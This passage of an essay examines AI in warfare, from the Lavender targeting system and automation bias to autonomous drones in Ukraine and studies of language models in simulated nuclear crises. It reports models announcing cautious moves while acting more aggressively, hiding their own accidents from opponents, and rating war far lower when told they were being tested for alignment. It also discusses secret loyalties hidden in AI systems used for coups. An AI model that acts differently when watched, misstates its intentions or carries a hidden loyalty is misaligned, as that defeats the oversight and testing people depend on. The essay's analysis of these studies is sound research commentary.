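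The officers said the army allowed wider use of the system after a check of several hundred names found that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure it was a man. The officers also said commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it didn't use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) states that the military told journalists it hadn't thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but that admission came from the unnamed officers. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records. Six officers agreeing on the main points is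 stronger evidence than one officer's account, though they may have seen only part of the process.

If the officers' figures are right, human approval could hardly have restrained anyone. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would put about 3,700 people on the list by mistake, and checking whether someone is male would catch very few of these errors.

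Abraham's investigation also bears on Arkin's hope that machines would take anger out of war. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. The software itself may have added no anger, but people decided how certain an identification had to be and how many bystanders could die, and they did so in the weeks after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Their anger could affect thousands of attacks through those settings, even if the person approving a particular target felt none.

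### Why people approve bad advice

Twenty seconds might be enough if people were good at noticing when a machine is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer that told them when something needed attention. It was usually right, but a few times it missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The researchers had told the students that the gauges were always accurate.

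Students using the computer responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was in front of them. An officer who behaved like these students would approve six or seven of every ten mistaken targets, even with a file that showed the mistake. Officers may do better than students because they are trained and know that approving a target will kill somebody.

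Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw pictures of children and of the destruction left by drone strikes, and were asked to treat the task as if lives depended on it. They then saw a rapid series of photographs, each marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random.

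When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The task was deliberately hard, and people who are unsure of their memory have reason to listen to a second opinion. But the robot had no information, so it could persuade participants only because they assumed it had some.

Over-trust depends partly on experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. This suggests that training could help, though a short course might teach an officer just enough to trust AI too much. Distrust can also kill people,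 as it did when the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after relying on their own mistaken reading of its course instead of their computers' correct one.

Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people rely on machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers in a war are. Fatigue used to slow an army down, but in a targeting office it may lead an officer to approve more attacks, because agreeing with the computer takes less effort than disputing it.

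American forces have used similar tools in the war with Iran. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that software including Anthropic's model Claude sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets for commanders. The Pentagon's chief AI officer boasted that one system, Maven, now does work that used to require people to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. In February an American strike hit a primary school in Iran, killing at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. Some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had been partly to blame. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, answered such concerns by telling the Senate that "humans make decisions", but that could be true even if those humans trusted the software far too much. Critics raised the problem of speed again at a hearing in Washington in September, according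 to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

A person who approves attacks using a decision-support system can still act on doubt if they have information that the software lacks, enough time to use it, and a commander who accepts a refusal. Someone who sees only the software's summary is in a weaker position than Petrov, who knew why his system might be wrong and could tell his superiors.

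### What a drone does when it loses its pilot

Jamming has given both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to use terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish an attack without its pilot. The pilot steers by a video signal and often loses it close to the target, where the drone is flying low and the enemy's jammers are strongest.

1. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen.
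2. Software on the drone records what that patch of the picture looks like and searches for the same pattern in each new frame.
3. When the pattern drifts to one side, the software steers the drone back towards it.
4. If a jammer cuts the link, the drone carries on, because it has its own camera and computer.

A person has still chosen the target, but he can't call off the attack once he has lost the link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that loses contact 500 metres from its target takes another 18 seconds to arrive. In that time a child could come round the corner or the driver could climb out with his hands up, and the pilot couldn't stop the drone even if he knew.

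Soldiers have accepted this loss of control for decades. Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of American policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about forty militaries have used weapons with some autonomy since the 1980s, including ships' guns that can shoot down missiles without an order. A radar-homing missile finds its own target after launch, and it will hit a radar even if someone has put the radar on top of a school. Horowitz considers such weapons an improvement on the area bombing of the Second World War. But a radar can be identified by its signal, while software that identifies objects by their appearance must interpret a street, which contains many more things it could mistake for a target.

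### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a block of flats near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times's evidence that no person was controlling the drone.

Investigators found a camera in the wreckage but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. These drones carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the stored pictures of the terrain that the drone used to stay on course, and the code for the kinds of object it was trained to attack. They think a person sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to choose its final target,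 such as a propane tank.

Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian crimes. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but their article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering it. The evidence for how it chose its target depends more on the experts' reading of the code.

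Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear the block of flats on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Its software had probably never selected the three people it killed. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. She may be right, but the deaths are poor evidence about whether machines choose worse targets than people, because the immediate cause was bad flying.

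People decided to attack a petrol station in a city. A US Army War College Press monograph on American policy (2026) recommends judging human control over the whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. At Zaporizhzhia this would mean asking who chose the petrol station and whether anyone cared that people lived next to it. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't restore the chance to stop an attack once it has begun. A pilot watching the video might have seen the people by the wall and turned away, though after Kherson nobody can assume that he would have.

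The attack probably wasn't the first autonomous killing of the war. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He gave few details, so a pilot may have already picked the targets. Ukraine has also tested a system that selects fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea by itself.

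People in Zaporizhzhia have hung about 240 miles of netting to protect against drones. They have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, a tactic that would make little sense against a human pilot. A drone that no longer recognises the tank might fly on harmlessly, or it might target something else that looks like one.

### Surrendering to a machine

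Anitin survived because someone understood his gestures. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and captured the defenders using only flying drones and ground robots. After one robot blew up near their dugout and another approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade was publicizing its own success, and few outsiders could check the details. Its soldiers were operating the robots by remote control, so the Russians were still surrendering to people who could read the sign.

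Software trained to recognise soldiers would have trouble recognising surrender, because a man who surrenders has the same uniform and body heat as a minute before, and his rifle may still be lying beside him. His intention has changed, and the software has to infer that from a gesture. Raised hands can mean surrender, but a man also raises his hands to climb out of a trench or throw a grenade. A single frame may not be enough to tell these apart, so the software must follow his movements over several seconds, perhaps through smoke or from directly overhead.

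Wounded people are also hard to recognize. Someone lying still may be dying or aiming a rifle, and a thermal camera shows a warm shape either way. In *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, Jaura (2026) warns that software could mistake a wounded fighter for an active threat, or a surrendering person's movements for an attack. Engineers could train the software on recordings of surrenders, but they would have few examples compared with the millions of ordinary pictures available, and frightened people don't all surrender in the same way.

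If drones spared anyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers would learn to walk to their positions with their hands up. Faking surrender to attack is a war crime, but that might not stop them. A human operator can guard against this by watching a soldier who surrenders, ordering him away from his weapon, and keeping a second drone nearby. A small attack drone that flies into its target cannot take a prisoner, so its owner would have to send something else or let the soldier go. Armies will be tempted to set the software to ignore doubtful surrenders, especially when they are losing men to fake ones.

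Human troops often fail to spare the wounded too. The drone pilots Reed described can see that the men they go back to kill are dying. A dying soldier is better off facing a pilot than a machine that can't recognise his wounds only if some pilots take those wounds into account. What happened at Bakhmut suggests that some do, but nobody knows what share.

### Ramos's mistake

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, has a strong personal reason to distrust human judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) recounts a battle in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised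 them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos still wants a person to decide whether to fire. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simple, but not in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from the context. Ramos thinks software only compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned, and he doesn't expect more data to turn that into judgement. He would gladly have used software that combined the reports and pointed out contradictions, as long as the decision to fire stayed with him.

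Ramos's own story can be used against his argument. He had experienced soldiers, good optics, air support and a human in charge, but human judgement still failed after twenty hours of the kind of strain that Heller says critics of autonomous weapons leave out. Ramos gives no example from that day of judgement catching something that a machine would have missed. He immediately told his commander that it had been his decision. Taking responsibility in this way matters for an army's honesty and discipline, but he did so after two men had been hurt.

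The objection doesn't show that a machine would have held its fire. The reports Ramos received all agreed, and software given the same reports would probably have reached the same conclusion. Agreement is also less reassuring when the reports can share an error. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. But if the snipers and gunners expected to see an enemy because of the radio intercepts, one wrong intercept could mislead all of them, and the chance of a shared mistake might be close to one in ten. A program that treated the reports as independent would have greatly underestimated that chance.

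Bo (2025), in a reply to Heller, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons as rivals, and to the claim that the weapons will be far more accurate. Comparing Ramos alone with a robot alone isn't useful in this case either, because a drone with a separate camera might have shown that the men on the ridge were Americans, whether a person or a machine then made the decision. Ramos's proposal that software should inform the officer and leave the decision to fire to him is sensible, but it depends on the officer weighing the advice well. An exhausted officer might dismiss a warning that contradicted his own snipers, and the experiments on over-trust suggest that he might also accept a recommendation to fire too easily.

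## How language models behave in simulated crises (2024–2026)

Heads of government can take the kind of advice Ramos wanted for officers, and McCauley expects AI to change their decisions to go to war, among others. The adviser would now probably be a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of human writing.

Since 2024, several teams have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Although nobody can check whether a model feels fear, researchers can check whether it acts as a frightened, doubtful or war-weary leader might, by backing away as the danger grows, waiting when the evidence is poor, or looking for a way out after heavy losses.

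### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of dealings between eight imaginary nations. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with one model running all eight nations in each simulation. Every day each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, others with no conflict. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

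All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. The simulated nations tended to enter arms races, sudden escalations were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The researchers note that the problem may be older than language models. They cite Emery, who found that wargames relying heavily on computers led to nuclear use more often than games played mainly by people. He suggested that this was because the computers left out non-material harms.

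Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest, how aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among the players or simply asked it for the team's decision. The simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds did not make them behave like people with those backgrounds. Later writers sometimes cite the study as proof that models are more aggressive than experts, but it supports a weaker claim, because the two groups agreed on about half the actions and the results varied with the method.

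Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

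In every turn a model went through three stages. It assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 actions to choose from:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender;
- a return to the positions held before the crisis;
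- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps;
- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and cities.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally raised a nuclear-level move by one to three steps. Only the side that had made the move knew the increase was unintended.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

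| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited strike in 95 per cent of games. Payne calls this nuclear use, while King's College London's summary of the study describes models "threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios". Some moves that rank above a limited strike on Payne's scale are only threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender, so the share of games in which a nuclear weapon actually hit something may be somewhat lower. All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated moves that were already extreme.

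No model made a concession in any of the roughly 650 moves, though models that were losing sometimes reduced their violence. The most accommodating action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of moves. No model chose the option to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline it was usually restrained, and it lost all four it played against the other models. When a scenario had a deadline, it won six of eight games and made a move at the level of a limited strike or higher in every one. In one game, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, and ordered a limited strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne admits he can't fully separate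 the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Two of his four deadline scenarios also included a warning that the model's country or its government was about to be destroyed.

### What the game rewarded

The scoring rules in Payne's simulation may explain some of the models' behaviour. After each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, in proportion to the gap between their moves. A lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and gained nothing, since saving lives earned no points. A human player who wanted to win under those rules would also have had little reason to concede.

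The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would make the model's allies defect, and in another, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. One country's leader was described as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Payne answers that every model played both countries and that the models' styles still differed under identical instructions. This is good evidence that the briefings didn't fully determine the results, but it doesn't show how any of the models would behave in a game that rewarded peace.

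Payne also had no human players under the same rules for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models. People escalate in wargames too, as American officers did when Lin-Greenberg told them that an aircrew had died. Players know that nobody will be hurt, so their caution in a game is a poor guide to their caution in office.

One result counts against the idea that language models always escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself for the full 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Payne suspects this restraint comes from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, but he can't confirm it from outside OpenAI.

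### One model, three experiments

Two studies published in August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 again, along with other models, and got very different results from each other.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had no opponent and had to pick one of five options for a real nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

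*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a board game in which two countries compete for a fictional resource. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, and each model chose only the final move. The model's country had nuclear weapons ready, the other had none, and a launch would win the game without risk of retaliation. The instructions said the leadership expected to win, and they didn't mention civilians or ethics.

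| | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | A limited strike or higher in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move of a game it should win | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and score |

The first two rows differ partly because one counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, or about 16 per side. If each move independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games of that length would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). A low rate per move can therefore become dangerous in a long crisis, where the same choice comes up repeatedly.

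The model was the same, so the rest of the gap must come from the set-up. Touchent's task resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, which GPT-5.2 nearly always gave. Calling the model hawkish or peaceful would be misleading without describing the task it was given.

### Something like reluctance

Touchent's design is especially useful for the question of human weakness because the enemy couldn't retaliate. If a model held back, fear of retaliation can't have been the reason.

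Five of the nine models launched almost regardless of the circumstances, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 often didn't. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side would lose without a launch, the figures rose to 97 and 90 per cent, so its restraint mostly disappeared when victory depended on the bomb.

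Touchent varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, in the version where Claude was already winning. When asked in English and told to reason in English, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs. When asked the same question but told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs or the deaths of millions, although the instructions hadn't. Even in English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral words, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

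Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons concentrates on their victims, and models learn the association. This is plausible but unproven, and no model mentioned Hiroshima. If it is right, some human reluctance to kill has survived in the models through the words people use, without anyone feeling it. The reluctance is also fragile. The plain English version produced launches 40 per cent of the time, and adding an instruction to reason in English raised this to 93 per cent.

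Payne's models also learned from human writing, including a large Cold War literature that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. He is impressed that Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened cities but never destroyed them, and says its training data contain no explicit rule to that effect. He can't know this. The difference between threatening a nuclear attack and carrying one out is also among the most familiar ideas in writing on deterrence, so a model could have learned both its threats and its restraint from the same books.

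### Cautious words and aggressive moves

These models' explanations often sound more cautious than their actions are. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that American graduate students had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects including Greenland and Taiwan. The models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. Yet in the exercises with a second round, all six chose significantly more severe actions in that round than in the first.

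The students escalated too, so escalation isn't unique to machines. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. These figures rest on only 63 and 45 group decisions, respectively. The students weren't experienced officials, and other students might have chosen differently.

Payne separated announcements from actions, so the two can be compared more directly. Claude's minor steps matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, from nuclear demonstrations to limited strikes, it did more than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, so an opponent who relied on its announcements would usually have underestimated its actions there.

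Expressing doubt also did little to change the models' behavior. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened to destroy the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 accurately described its own poor forecasting but did not forecast any better. There was at least one exception, in which Claude was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. It noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. This was the sort of doubt Petrov had, and it also worked in the game, which Claude eventually won.

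Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider revealing their own accidents, but none told its opponent that a move had been unintended. The models also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, even after having accidents themselves. Jervis had described the same mistake in human leaders, and a model that copies human reasoning can evidently copy this mistake too.

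In Payne's simulations, the other side stepped down after only four of the 28 moves that were at the level of a limited strike or higher and were followed by another turn. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but his scoring rules would explain the result equally well, because a side that stepped down lost territory.

### When the model knows somebody is watching

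Even a model that acts cautiously in a simulation may not usually be cautious. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each either high or low. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

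Average willingness was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average fell to 7.3, and willingness fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The models mainly gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support, and didn't clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. Chupilkin says this shows that the models respond to being told about a test, but doesn't prove deception. Buyers face the same practical problem either way, because telling a system that it is being tested for safety will make it look more peaceful than it may be in use.

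In the version without the extra sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the models' answers, and military deaths and economic cost had the smallest. Kant expected those two burdens to make citizens refuse a war, but a model advising a government would apparently give them little weight. The question didn't say whose soldiers would die, however, and it listed public support separately, so a model might have assumed that the public had already taken the deaths and costs into account. Human leaders might also give similar answers, but nobody has asked them the same question.

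Chupilkin's study, seven months after Payne's, covered 20 models but none of Payne's three. Results for a particular model therefore go out of date soon after publication. The sensitivity to wording has lasted longer, appearing in studies from 2024 and September 2026.

### Advice to a leader

The pledges of human control over nuclear weapons don't rule out machine advice. Jensen and colleagues note that a model could still influence which assessments and options reach the people who decide.

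Language models can give a leader different advice when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and a milder response in others. DeepSeek's model did this for 42 per cent of questions.

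This inconsistency would be a serious weakness if a leader consulted the model only once, because he would see one confident recommendation and not the four others he might have received. Asking repeatedly would reveal the disagreement, but it would also let a leader who has already made up his mind keep asking until he got the answer he wanted. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that advice at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A consistent model isn't necessarily safe either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it recommended nuclear attacks most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

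The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. In the same situations, they recommended nuclear threats or attacks in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, since states have different forces and doctrines. But an American president who asked such a model what North Korea would do might get a prediction based on North Korea's reputation, and the leaders Jervis studied already relied too much on other states' reputations.

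Clausewitz's hesitant generals knew that they were guessing, but a leader who gets fluent advice from a language model may not feel that he is, especially when the advice includes reasons and refers to stability. These experiments can't show whether leaders become less hesitant, because in all of them the model's answer was the final decision. A better experiment would compare how often real officials waited, asked for more information or changed their minds in the same crisis with and without a model's advice.

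### How a war ends if neither side gets tired

Unlike the chess program that Kissinger and his co-authors imagined, Payne's models could end the game by surrendering at any time, but neither side ever did. A machine therefore needs a reason to prefer stopping as well as permission to stop, and Payne's scoring provided no such reason.

The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 is the closest these studies come to a war in which neither side tires. It was fairly mild but inconclusive. One side had lost a little ground, and neither had given in when the simulation stopped them at turn 40. In a real war, somebody would have to step in to stop the fighting, and several parties might.

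**Loss of assets.** An army of machines has to stop when it runs out of machines, and its general staff could set an earlier limit, such as withdrawing after losing 40 per cent of the force. In Payne's simulation, if both sides kept launching limited nuclear strikes, each lost about 23 per cent of its conventional force a turn and would have less than half left after three turns. But factories can replace machines, and an enemy who discovers the 40 per cent limit knows exactly how much he has to destroy. A government would therefore keep the limit secret, and then the enemy couldn't tell how close the war was to ending.

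A government can call off its machines when the war is no longer worth fighting. Suppose a province is worth 100 to it, and each further month of fighting raises its chance of winning the province by 2 percentage points, an expected gain of 2. If a month's losses in lives and money amount to 5, a government that looks only one month ahead should stop. If machines cut those losses to 1, it should continue until a month adds less than one percentage point. On these invented numbers, reducing the losses makes the war longer but not endless, provided that the machines cost money to use and the government judges its progress honestly. The people who can stop the war would also have to admit that they had failed.

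Governments could agree that their machines will stop fighting on a certain date, or write such a date into their own systems. GPT-5.2's behaviour is a reason for caution about this. If the side that is ahead on the last day keeps what it holds, the side that is behind has a strong reason to gamble just before the end. Axelrod's model of the trenches implies the same problem, because holding fire benefits each side only while the two expect to meet again. An unpredictable end would help. If each day had a one in ten chance of being the last, neither side would know when to make its final attack. It would also help if the end of the fighting did not decide who kept the territory.

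The advantage of exhaustion over loss limits, end dates and political orders is that it affects both armies whether or not their governments agree to it. A loss limit or an end date in one side's software doesn't change the other's, and a side that stops alone may lose. Of the three, political orders can respond best to what the enemy does, because a government can offer to stop if the other side stops too.

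Models may be more useful for ending a war than Payne's results suggest. His list of actions let a model propose a ceasefire only if it also halted its own military activity, so it couldn't offer to stop on condition that the enemy did. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their questions with a "None of the above" option that let models write their own proposal. In the arms-control scenarios, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A leader who wants to end a war would probably get better advice by asking a model to draft terms than by asking it for the next move.

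## Replacing human restraint with rules or with machines that refuse (1917–2026)

None of Payne's models surrendered, but in the spring of 1917 much of the French army refused to attack. On 16 April General Robert Nivelle had opened an offensive on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, promising to break the German line within two days. The army suffered well over 100,000 casualties in a few weeks without breaking the line. From the end of April, battalions resting behind the front began to refuse orders to return to it.

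In a 1967 study of the army's own records, the historian Guy Pedroncini counted about 250 incidents in 68 divisions, more than half the army. He estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 men mutinied, though some later historians give higher figures. The men asked for leave, better food, peace, and an end to attacks that achieved nothing. Most of the troops already in the trenches stayed there. Leonard Smith, who followed one division through the war in *Between Mutiny and Obedience* (1994), argues that the soldiers were in effect bargaining with their commanders, agreeing to hold the line but refusing to die in another hopeless attack.

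Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, punished some of the mutineers and gave the rest much of what they wanted. Courts martial passed more than 500 death sentences, and the army carried out about fifty at most. Pétain improved food and leave, and for the rest of 1917 he attacked only on short stretches of front, after enormous bombardments. He reportedly said he was waiting for the tanks and the Americans.

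The mutinies therefore limited only French attacks, and only for some months. The war went on for another year and a half, and the British began their own offensive at Ypres that July. Pétain's remark also shows that a commander whose men refuse may look for other men, or for machines that need fewer of them.

German sailors had a more decisive effect in 1918. At the end of October their admirals planned a last battle against the British fleet, although the government had already asked for an armistice. Crews on several battleships refused to sail, stokers put out the fires under the boilers, and the admirals called off the attack. The revolt spread from the port of Kiel to Berlin within days, and the armistice followed on 11 November. Germany had already lost the war, so the sailors didn't end it, but they probably prevented a battle. They could do this because a battleship needed over a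 thousand men, including some to shovel the coal.

### Many hands

One argument drawn from cases like these is that large-scale violence has always required the cooperation of many people, so enough of them could stop it by refusing. If machines do the work, a leader no longer needs those people's consent. This argument doesn't depend on soldiers being kind or frightened.

Anthropic uses this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The company writes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that AI could remove this check. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic is asking. The passage is about seizing power rather than war between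 states. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument at greater length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about a head of state who replaces soldiers with systems loyal only to him, about developers who hide a secret loyalty in a system that others will use, and about a small group with sole access to the most capable AI. The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows why obedient machines would help such people. The plotters wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

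The number of people needed to kill on a large scale was already falling before AI. The 334 bombers that burned Tokyo in March 1945 carried about 11 men each, so roughly 3,700 airmen killed over 100,000 people in one night. People still have to build, repair and supply the machines, and a strike in a drone factory could stop an army much as the stokers stopped a fleet. But factory workers are far from the killing and may not know what the next batch is for, whereas the stokers knew where their ship was going.

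The argument's main weakness is that the many people needed to carry out orders have so often been willing. Thousands of people staffed the Nazi camps, and most armies in most wars have obeyed. The check seems to work when people have a personal reason to refuse, as the French infantry and the German sailors did because they wanted to survive, but conscience alone has been less reliable. However, a leader who expects refusal may never give the order, and historians can't count orders that were never given.

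### What a treaty would keep

One way to replace the lost check is to forbid certain machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow the rest under restrictions. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 included aiming only at objects that are military by nature, limiting how long and over what area a weapon operates, keeping it away from civilians, and having a human supervisor who can switch it off in time.

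The ban on targeting people would keep a person involved where mercy and surrender matter most, and the ban on unpredictable weapons would protect a commander's ability to know what he is ordering. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war still require him to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, but it is hard to see how he can do so without knowing where the weapon will strike.

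The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows why the restrictions matter as much as the bans. If Ukrainian experts are right that its software was searching for something like a propane tank, a ban on machines that target people might not have covered it, but a rule keeping such weapons away from civilians would have. Neither rule would cover Lavender, because an officer approved each target, even if quickly.

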